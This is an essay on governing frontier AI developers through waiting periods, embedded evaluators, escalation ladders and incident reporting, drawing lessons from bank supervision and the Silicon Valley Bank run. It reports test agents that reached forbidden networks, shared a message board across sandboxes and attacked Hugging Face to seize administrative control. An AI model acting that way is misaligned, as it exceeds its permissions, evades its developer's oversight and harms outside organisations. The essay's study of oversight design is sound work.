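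The second and fifth principles would give regulators a real power to stop. But some official would later have to decide what "unacceptable" and "matching" mean, probably under pressure and with a company's launch date approaching. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, doubted that policymakers could yet design good standards for AI systems that help to build other AI systems. It opposed imposing any for the time being, while conceding that work in this area rested mostly on faith in the developers. The summer's incidents have weakened the case for waiting but have not made the standards easier to write.

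At the end of November none of this was law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, which Casar promoted on the night Amodei's essay appeared. The three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass, as thezvi lists them, are meant to restrain China and would not put American developers under supervision. A federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now if Congress used it to override the laws of states such as California. Amodei opposes this. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

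### The waiting period

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a short version to itself. For 14 days, it bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models, except for safety research.

The arithmetic of the longer version is simple. Suppose that each new model helps to build the next one, but must first wait a fixed number of days. The loop from model to successor then takes at least that long, so

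most loops in a year = 365 ÷ length of the wait in days

A waiting period limits only how often improvements in AI can feed back into AI development. A 90-day wait allows about four of these loops a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit. New models might still come out more often, because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

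The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast developers are moving. Hyperdimensional estimated that new models used to arrive every six to nine months, then every three to four, and that automated research might cut this to one or two. A 60-day wait would make little difference at the old pace. If models came every month or two, it would constrain developers almost all the time, as a speed limit should. But it wouldn't limit the size of each step, so a very large jump in capability could go ahead after the same wait as any other.

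The wait combines a legal rule fixed in advance with official discretion. A much more capable model triggers a halt to work on successors, and an official then decides whether to prolong the halt. Each part has a weakness that bank supervisors would recognise.

Developers can easily avoid the wait if legislators compare each model only with the one before it. A developer could release five successive models, each 10 per cent better than the last, and improve by 61 per cent in total without ever waiting. Banks did much the same when they wrote credit lines of just under a year. Legislators could fix this by comparing every model with the last one that completed a wait.

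The exemption for safety work needs policing too. A model that improves the software for monitoring training runs may well improve the runs too, so someone has to decide whether that counts as safety work. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?*, rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. All of this happens inside the company, so the wait would be almost impossible to enforce without someone there to watch.

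The extension matters most. During the waiting period, the model is barred from working on its successor even if officials do nothing, but once the period ends, it can start that work unless they intervene. An agency with an unfinished review would then have to extend the period on incomplete evidence or let it lapse. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors faced a similar choice in 2021 and delayed action.

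Reviews may well be unfinished after 60 or 90 days. In 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It worked with internal data from mid-August to late October and published its conclusions on 5 November. Some of these concerned models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and a 90-day wait starting that day would have ended on 13 October, more than three weeks before publication. METR was not working to such a deadline and might have met one. But OpenAI took about 55 days after first noticing stray internet traffic to understand what its agents had done, and the specialists who examined Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity in 2021 took 78 days to deliver their findings. The proposed range looks about right for a review that goes smoothly but too short for one that finds something strange.

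One remedy is to make the wait last until a named official ends it. This protects the public if the agency is slow, but it also lets the agency block a company by doing nothing. A compromise would be one automatic extension of, say, 30 days if the evaluators certify that they have not finished, after which the official must decide and give reasons.

A waiting period would do companies real harm. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", Freedom Bunker reports, because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. A waiting period does less harm than a standstill of the same length, since the company can still sell the new model. But a developer that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead, which is probably why Anthropic's own waiting period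 lasts only 14 days.

### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

The embedded evaluator was the part of Amodei's plan that had progressed furthest by December. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, six days after he made the commitment, and gave a team from METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

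Anthropic also compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The table shows how the two differ.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The files and staff they ask for, by law | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with some exclusions | Employee-like in principle; details unsettled in September |
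| Who pays | A public agency | METR, from donations | Anthropic, for now |
| Who appoints | A public agency | Anthropic chooses the organisation | Anthropic chooses the organisation |
| Publication | Findings stay secret | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | More limited rights than METR's |
| Escalation | From finding to formal order | No formal ladder; METR can object in public | No formal ladder |
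| Power to stop | Yes, through the agency | No | No |

#### Access

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal access, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. thezvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully met in practice.

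Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small will spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork. He sells security services and has no special knowledge of the arrangement, but his argument fits what happened in banking, where Silicon Valley Bank's larger team never got round to properly examining interest-rate risk.

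#### Pay and appointment

Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and should not depend on the company financially. Its deal with Accenture fits this poorly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, given its "importance and urgency". Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators who do no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

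METR does better on this count because it is funded by donations and takes no fee, although developers give it free access to models and computing credits for evaluations and research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions its independence, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The more basic weakness is that Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else next time, whereas a bank cannot replace its examiners by picking a different firm.

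#### Publication

The AI arrangement is better than banking's because the public can see findings earlier. The public could not read supervisors' findings on Silicon Valley Bank until it had collapsed. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices while there is still time to act on them, and can say publicly that a redaction goes too far. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over publication, but Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

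METR's work of 5 November, which Anthropic says is separate from the embedded arrangement, shows how publication can give outsiders more than a company's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and it said that the company's public report understated how much the work was speeding up.

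They could not check METR's version either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a good argument against telling the public. It would not have ruled out telling a government agency that could keep the evidence secret and act on it, as bank supervisors do, but no such agency existed.

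It is also unclear what effect METR's conclusions had. Later that month, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. METR's work may have influenced him, but Anthropic was free to ignore it. Diario TI reports that he describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

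OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators similar access. Around the end of that month the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

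KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives incompatible accounts from OpenAI and three employees it fired. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing people for raising concerns. It also says it strongly agrees with the recommendations in the letter the three later published, which urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

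The researchers call OpenAI's reasons for firing them a pretext. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

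*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that most outsiders who discussed the firings believed the researchers, but that is evidence of OpenAI's reputation, not of what happened. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. No outsider had the authority to examine any such evidence and judge who was right.

Even on OpenAI's account, the episode shows a weakness in voluntary evaluation. Evaluators learn a great deal from employees who are willing to explain things, and employees will explain less if they cannot tell what counts as helping an evaluator and what counts as leaking. In banking, federal law settles part of this by making it a crime to corruptly obstruct an examination. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help if the company also stated in writing,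 in advance, what staff may tell an evaluator.

### Is an embedded evaluator only an auditor?

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that AI companies have copied the least important feature of bank supervision. They say supervision works because the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, because the supervisor has a series of increasingly severe measures that everyone knows beforehand, and because that series ends in a power to act. An evaluator who works on site has none of these, even with the right to publish. They call such an evaluator an auditor and say that an audit "arrives after the training run".

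Participating developers would all contribute to a fund, administered by an independent body, that pays the evaluators. Concerns would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to that body, with a time limit at each step. A person who does not report to the chief executive could halt a training run above a stated amount of computing, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. Developers could set this up by contract. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, is a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, it examined its own members and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

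The complaint about timing is slightly unfair, since embedded evaluators are supposed to "watch models take shape in training", according to Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. The rest of the argument is sound, though bank supervision supports it less than Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had independent pay, a series of escalating steps and the power to stop, but nothing forced them to escalate. The proposed time limits address that failure, so they deserve more emphasis than the power to stop.

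A power to stop a developer is also weak if it rests on a contract. The developer can decline to renew the contract or negotiate the triggers until none is ever met. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and expect that a lasting arrangement would need a law.

Anthropic replies in part by agreeing. In the November essay Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he would give regulators the power to block a model. Evaluators would then inspect and report while an agency decided, which is a sensible division of work so long as the agency exists. He earlier defended starting without one because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the meantime evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts"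 whether a company does what it claims. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, sees less need for any of this. He says a company that is not confident in a product's safety should not release it. Withholding release would not have helped in July, when the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

### Who watches the officials?

Some critics worry more about regulators than about AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also thinks such rules let established companies keep out newcomers.

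The second objection is weaker than it looks. The rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, and a waiting period would hold back whichever company had just moved ahead, which should help rivals catch up. A newcomer that reached the frontier would still need lawyers and compliance staff, which would burden a small company more than Google.

The first objection is serious because an agency that can extend a waiting period can also extend it for a company the president dislikes, or never extend it for anyone. From 2025, new leaders loosened American bank supervision, mostly without new laws. AI supervisors would have the same kind of discretion in a more politically charged industry. Published reasons, equal treatment of similar models and a right of appeal to a court would limit abuse. They cannot make a reluctant agency act, which is another reason to choose the default carefully.

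Regulatory capture is less visible, and Wills considers it a particular danger where companies can pay far more than the government, as AI developers can. Examiners can also defer to companies without being promised a job. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reported to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its examiners deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up.

Three years later the same Reserve Bank dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding about Goldman's handling of conflicts of interest. The Reserve Bank rejected her account, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* later published her secret recordings, in which colleagues sounded anxious not to antagonise Goldman. As at OpenAI, the reasons for the dismissal remained in dispute.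 But Segarra worked for the supervisor, not the company, so independent pay did not prevent the kind of deference Beim had described.

Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this familiarity, but some knowledge would be lost. METR's staff at Anthropic already work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Giving two organisations the same question would also help, because each would know the other might find what it had missed.

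### A ladder for one unresolved finding

Suppose a law or contract lets an outside agency stop a developer. On Monday 1 March 2027, an embedded evaluator reports that agents in a training run keep reaching the internet, although the developer has forbidden it. The dates and steps below are invented, but the route follows the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, with a default action added at every step. In practice, each entry in the second column would name a person.

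| Deadline | Who decides | What they must do | What happens if they do nothing | What a written override can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March (day 2) | Head of the training team | Fix the fault or dispute the finding | The affected runs pause | Keep them going until 8 March |
| 8 March (day 7) | Chief executive | Show the evaluator that the fix works | All runs with the same tools pause | Keep them going until 15 March; the board gets a copy |
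| 15 March (day 14) | Chair of the board's safety committee | Close the finding with the evaluator's agreement | The newest model stops helping to build its successor | Postpone this until 31 March; the agency gets a copy |
| 31 March (day 30) | Head of the agency | Close the finding or issue an order | The developer may not start a frontier training run or release a frontier model | Postpone this once, until 30 April, with published reasons |
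| 30 April (day 60) | Head of the agency | Close the finding or issue an order | The restrictions become a formal order | None |

Each override expires on the next date in the table, so a more senior person has to make a new decision. Safety work continues throughout. A developer that thinks the finding is wrong can appeal to the agency, but the pause stays in place during the appeal because otherwise every finding would be appealed.

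If OpenAI's on-call staff had reported the agents' message board as a serious finding on 27 June 2026, this ladder would have paused the test on 29 June. The head of the team could have kept the test going until 4 July and the chief executive until 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. Two bad decisions in a row would therefore still have allowed the attack. But the chief executive would have had to sign one of them, whereas in reality the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. If the ladder had started with the first sighting around 26 May, it would have reached the agency by 25 June.

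Silicon Valley Bank would have been a harder case. Its supervisors delivered six liquidity findings on 2 November 2021, so a 60-day deadline would have fallen on 1 January 2022, before interest rates began to rise. No bank can rebuild its stress tests in 60 days, so the default restriction would have had to be one the bank could follow at once, such as buying no more long-dated bonds. It is doubtful that examiners would have connected findings about liquidity to a restriction on bond purchases.

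The ladder is weakest at the bottom, because nothing happens until somebody calls a finding serious, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June. The law or contract should therefore list events that always count as serious, such as an agent reaching a network its developer had closed to it or taking over the administration of a service. This would stop some harmless tests for a few days. Nobody can list every serious event in advance, so staff would still have to judge the unfamiliar ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record which incidents they classed as minor. Whoever makes that judgement should have to sign it, and the evaluator should see it the same day.

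## Crises that unfold in hours, and the data needed to follow them

Even a two-day deadline, which is short for an official, can be too slow for a bank run. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank less than two days after the bank announced its bond losses. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face went from a first foothold to administrative control in under 13 hours. When events move that fast, officials have to work with the information, powers and plans they already have.

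### The run, 8 to 14 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank made its announcement on Wednesday 8 March, after the New York stock market closed. Few people in the market expected a crisis. A week earlier, 12 of the 24 share analysts whose ratings the Federal Reserve counted had recommended buying the bank's shares, and only one had recommended selling. The timing was unlucky because Silvergate, a smaller Californian bank that served digital-asset firms, said the same day that it would wind down.

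Customers then withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, about 25 per cent of all deposits, according to Senate testimony by California DFPI (2023), the state's financial regulator. That averages $1.75 billion an hour, and the rate during office hours must have been much higher. By the end of Thursday 9 March, the bank had a negative cash balance of about $958 million.

Silicon Valley Bank still owned tens of billions of dollars in bonds. A bank short of cash normally borrows against its bonds, either from the Federal Reserve's discount window or from one of the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are regional lenders owned by their member banks. Scott and Kortje treat both as lenders of last resort. But the lender must control the bonds before it lends, and Silicon Valley Bank had pledged few of its bonds to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found that the bank could not move the others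 to the Federal Reserve quickly enough from its custodian, the firm that held them, or from its Home Loan Bank.

That evening and into Friday morning, the bank told supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more during the day. The regulator closed it that morning.

Even a well-rehearsed bank probably could not have met those withdrawals. At the end of 2022, securities made up 55 per cent of the company's $212 billion in assets, or about $117 billion. After the sale it announced on Wednesday, it had about $96 billion of securities left at book value, and perhaps $80 billion at market prices. It could have pledged every remaining bond and still fallen short, though it might also have borrowed against some of its loans. Steven Kelly, a researcher at Yale, similarly said that no liquidity rule could be strict enough to stop a run on a "fundamentally unviable bank"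 (Rugaber, 2023, *Top banking regulator blames SVB collapse on ‘mismanagement’*).

If its collateral had been quicker to pledge, the bank might still have stayed open for part of Friday, perhaps until the weekend, giving officials time to look for a buyer. But emergency loans to an insolvent bank pay the fastest depositors in full and leave less for the deposit insurance fund and anyone who waited.

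The authorities spent the weekend deciding what to do. To protect uninsured depositors, they had to invoke the "systemic risk exception", a legal power for failures that threaten the wider banking system. This required two-thirds majorities on the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the Treasury Secretary had to agree after consulting the president. They announced the guarantee on Sunday evening, a little over two days after the closure. The Federal Reserve also announced a programme to lend to banks against the face value of their bonds, even though the bonds' market price had fallen.

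Withdrawals at other banks continued on Monday, when 19 banks suffered runs, according to *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024). The money left throughout the day, so depositors were not simply acting on decisions they had made before the guarantee. Formally, the guarantee covered only Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, which may help explain why customers of other banks kept withdrawing money. The same economists wrote on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), that the unusual outflows stopped on Tuesday 14 March.

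### How the run compares with earlier ones

*Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), by the economist Jonathan Rose for the St. Louis Fed, compares the most severe American runs since 1984. The table gives his figures, with the average daily loss added in the last column.

| Bank | Run began | Insured share of deposits | Share withdrawn | Time taken | Average loss per business day |
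|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 7 May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 business days | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | 8 September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 business days | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | 15 September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 business days | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 day | 25% |
| Signature | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected | 1 day | 20% |
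| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 business days | 6% to 11% |

Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits almost six times as fast as Continental Illinois and about 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual. These rates are averages, and the pace of a run can vary from day to day. First Republic lost 14 per cent of its deposits on the first day and 23 per cent on the next business day, then lost the rest more slowly.

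Rose doubts that smartphones account for most of the speed of the 2023 runs. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s. Continental's customers could order transfers from their own computer terminals, and an official at the time described the run as a "lightning fast" removal of deposits from around the world. Even in the Depression, most of the money that left banks went by wire.

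Online banking has since let households and small firms withdraw money at a similar speed, which Rose thinks might save them several hours or a day or two. But big corporate depositors made most of the withdrawals in all these episodes, and there is little evidence that technology delayed them by days in 1984 or 2008.

The depositors had changed more. Continental's large customers came from many industries, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's large customers had investors in common. Many of Signature's and Silvergate's customers were digital-asset firms that used those banks' payment networks to pay each other instantly. A firm on such a network could see when its trading partners stopped using it. Signature's run involved only about 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each.

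### Social media or private warnings?

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve's reviewers thought that social media and the bank's close network of investors had both fuelled the run. The same month, Daniel (2023) reported in *Twitter poses a risk to the financial system* on what he called the first major study of the subject. In it, Cookson and colleagues found that banks with more exposure to Twitter had worse share returns in March 2023, and that share prices moved with negative tweets within the day.

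Those findings are better evidence about investors than about depositors. Cipriani and colleagues later compared share prices with payments and found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 per cent over the period suffered a run. Tweets and share prices can also move together because both respond to the same bad news.

The journalists Rai, Chapman and colleagues reported in *Forget the ‘Twitter-fueled bank run.’* (2023), citing unnamed sources, that wealthy venture capitalists had privately warned founders to withdraw their money as fast as possible. This fits the size of the withdrawals, because a few hundred finance chiefs with large accounts can empty a bank without most of the public noticing.

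In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, announced preliminary findings from a newer review, which she had commissioned from the consultancy Starling Advisory Group. Another firm, Charles River Associates, had studied social media and found that it did not trigger the run. It also found no evidence that social media sped up the run. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that about 96 per cent of the social media discussion came after the failure was inevitable.

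That percentage is less decisive than it sounds, since a few early posts by well-known investors could matter more than thousands of later ones. It also depends on when the failure became inevitable, and the Federal Reserve did not publish the full report with Bowman's announcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned the choice of Starling because of its ties to Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when the Fed loosened its rules. She said the findings appeared to "rewrite history", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

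On balance, the evidence better supports connections among depositors as the explanation, though public posts may have sped up the withdrawals. If these connections mattered more than technology, as Rose argues, supervisors need to know which depositors are likely to act together. Monitoring Twitter on 9 March would not have told them this, because it would have missed the private calls. Regulators should assume faster withdrawals by uninsured depositors at every bank if technology was the main cause.

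### What supervisors could see, and how often

American banks file detailed quarterly accounts that show how much of their deposits are uninsured, but not who holds those deposits or whether the holders share an investor. The largest banks also file a separate liquidity return with the Federal Reserve every day, while banks in Silicon Valley Bank's class file it every month.

Some banks also file a shorter weekly balance sheet showing their position each Wednesday. The March panic began after the close of business on Wednesday 8 March and was over by Wednesday 15 March. A bank in the weekly sample could therefore have suffered a run and borrowed to replace the lost deposits without either return showing how close it had come to failing.

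Payments provide much faster information. When a large depositor leaves, the bank usually sends the money to another bank over Fedwire, a Federal Reserve payment system. Every transfer produces a record of the time, the amount, and the sending and receiving banks. The records Cipriani and colleagues used do not identify the customer. In the last quarter of 2022, Fedwire carried over 750,000 transfers a day, worth more than $4 trillion.

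They started with 4,463 banking companies and kept the 663 that sent at least 30 payments on an average day, because one large transfer can make a less active bank look as if it is in trouble. For each of the 663, they compared each day's net outflow with the bank's own history:

score = (today's net outflow − the bank's usual net outflow) ÷ the usual day-to-day variation

The usual variation is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a bank's daily figures spread around their average. The researchers counted a run when the score exceeded five on any day from 9 to 14 March. Suppose a bank's inflows and outflows normally balance, with a standard deviation of $40 million. A net outflow of $120 million would score three and might just reflect a busy day. A net outflow of $240 million would score six and count as a run.

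By this test, 22 banks had runs, although only two failed in those days. Some lost the equivalent of 10 per cent of their assets in a day. The value of payments leaving these banks rose much more than their number, which suggests that the runs came from a few large depositors. Payments through another system, which handles wages, bills and other small transfers, looked about normal.

The timing of the payments also helped show what spread the panic. On Friday 10 March, most of the outflow from these banks came after the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. Banks with publicly traded shares were more likely to suffer runs, perhaps because depositors can all see a falling share price at once and infer that others are worried.

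Most of the money went to banks with over $250 billion in assets. On Monday those large banks reduced their payments to the banks in trouble, but not to others. The researchers think they were being cautious because they could see from incoming transfers which banks depositors were fleeing. If so, private firms were using payment data to protect themselves within one business day.

The surviving banks mostly borrowed instead of selling bonds. Every bank that suffered a run borrowed from a Home Loan Bank, and some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. In the June 2026 version of their study, Cipriani and colleagues add that the survivors eventually replaced lost uninsured deposits with insured ones, on which they paid higher interest. Access to cash could therefore save a bank if it could wait for depositors to return.

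The runs were easier to identify afterwards than they would have been at the time, because the researchers knew which week to examine and many banks with weaker finances had no run. A live alarm would have to cover all 663 banks throughout the year, or about 166,000 bank-days. A false alarm on one bank-day in a thousand would mean about three a week. Officials could probably handle that many if each alarm went to someone who could phone the bank and judge the answer.

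### What faster data could have changed on 9 March

With a live alarm, supervisors could have recognised the run during the day on Thursday instead of relying on what the managers told them that evening. They could have used the extra hours to call possible buyers, help the bank free its collateral and check on banks with similar customers, such as Signature.

But the most useful measures would have taken much longer. The table is a rough judgement of how much could have been done on the day.

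| Measure | Time needed | Possible on 9 March? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the run from payment records | Minutes to hours | Yes, with a system ready to do it |
| Borrow against bonds already pledged | Hours | Yes, but the bank had pledged few |
| Move other bonds to the discount window | Hours if rehearsed, longer if not | The bank tried and was too slow |
| Write a workable plan for emergency funding | Months | No |
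| Find more varied depositors and reduce the bet on interest rates | Years | No |

Supervisors had known about the funding plan since November 2021, so they would have learned little about it from new data. The Starling review similarly found that supervisors had identified the bank's main vulnerabilities by March 2022, or should have done. It attributed the delay in acting partly to a culture in which staff felt safer doing nothing until they were certain, a problem that faster data would not have solved.

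In a February 2024 speech, Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, asked for supervision with more "speed, force, and agility". All three would have helped in 2021 and 2022, but by 9 March 2023 more forceful supervision could have done little. In an earlier speech quoted by GARP (2024), an association of risk managers, Barr described Silicon Valley Bank's failure as "a textbook case of mismanagement" that made depositors lose confidence.

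Regulators have since paid more attention to preparation. In July 2023 the banking agencies advised banks to keep several sources of emergency cash and to test them regularly. In May 2024 Barr said regulators were exploring whether to require larger banks to keep enough cash and ready collateral to cover a share of their uninsured deposits.

Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $158 billion in uninsured deposits, judging by the share that left on Thursday, the first day of the run. Cash and collateral worth 27 per cent of those deposits would have covered Thursday's withdrawals. Covering Friday's expected withdrawals as well would have taken about 90 per cent, which would leave a bank little room for ordinary lending. Requiring banks to hold a share between those two levels would mainly give them more time, though depositors might also be less inclined to run if they knew the bank could pay them.

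Supervisors also need to work faster between crises. Michael Hsu, the former head of the OCC, wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. He recommends automated checks for routine requirements, continuous monitoring for medium risks and full examinations for the most serious ones. He would also have supervisors set priorities continuously instead of annually. The Federal Reserve's changes under Bowman are more modest. Unresolved concerns now go to senior officials in a monthly report, which would have been useful in 2022 but too infrequent to follow the run in March 2023.

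### Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

AI regulators have no equivalent of Fedwire. They depend mainly on developers to report incidents, and the deadlines vary widely.

| Law or rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks: computer-security incident rule | 36 hours | The bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | Its main federal regulator |
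| California: SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state's AI office |
| European Union: AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The developer learns of a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

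A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers more exact deadlines for a first report. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The bank rule looks strict beside most of these, but it covers computer failures and attacks, not runs on deposits. Its 36-hour deadline is also almost three times as long as the agents in the Hugging Face attack needed to gain administrative control, and a 15-day deadline is 27 times as long. A report that arrives at either deadline is too late to help stop such an attack, but it can warn other possible victims and help officials find the cause.

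In all of these regimes, the deadline runs only from when the company knows about the incident, so it would not have helped with the longest delays of 2026. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days, and the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board on 27 June did not think they had a serious incident to report. A deadline could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI then took to tell Australia, if the breach had counted as a reportable incident.

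California might well not have required a report of an agent reading internal files on a foreign government's website. SB 53 requires reports of events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent's actions fit none of these categories neatly, and lawyers could argue for weeks over whether the Hugging Face attack does.

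Legislators could set a short deadline for reporting a few basic facts, such as that an agent entered an outside organisation's system without permission. The first report could be two sentences long, with an explanation due later. A company would then have less reason to wait until it understood everything, which was the mistake OpenAI admitted in Australia. The drawback is that the agency would receive more reports of trivial events and would need people to sort them.

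### A live feed from AI developers

A developer could also send some information continuously. The Fedwire study is encouraging because the researchers found 22 runs without knowing any depositor's name. An AI feed could likewise record that an event happened, and when and where, without revealing what a model was working on. The table lists possible contents of such a feed, with examples from the incidents of 2026.

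| Kind of information | What the developer would send | What it might have shown in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | When staff start using a new model, on how many tasks, and with which permissions | That OpenAI was testing models with some safeguards switched off |
| Agent activity | Attempts to reach blocked networks, use of unfamiliar passwords, messages between agents in separate sandboxes | Internet traffic and a shared message board in May |
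| Security alerts | When each alert arrived, who assessed it, how serious they thought it was, and when they closed it | The decision on 27 June to let the test continue |

The third row may be the most valuable because it records human decisions as well as machine activity. An outside evaluator who saw that decision the same day could have asked why agents that had moved through the network posed no danger. This would not have required new detection technology.

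False alarms would be a bigger problem than they are in banking. OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. If an automatic check wrongly flagged one run in a million, every billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. One person spending half an hour on each would need more than 12 working weeks to review them. The agency or evaluator would have to group similar alarms and examine only a sample of the least serious.

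Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an AI agent than for a bank. Cipriani and colleagues could compare each bank's payments with its own earlier ones. A newly trained model has no past activity to compare, and its predecessor may be a poor guide because the new model was built to do more. A sudden change in an agent's activity might therefore mean danger or just an improved product. Fixed limits, such as a ban on certain network connections, would be easier to monitor than departures from a pattern.

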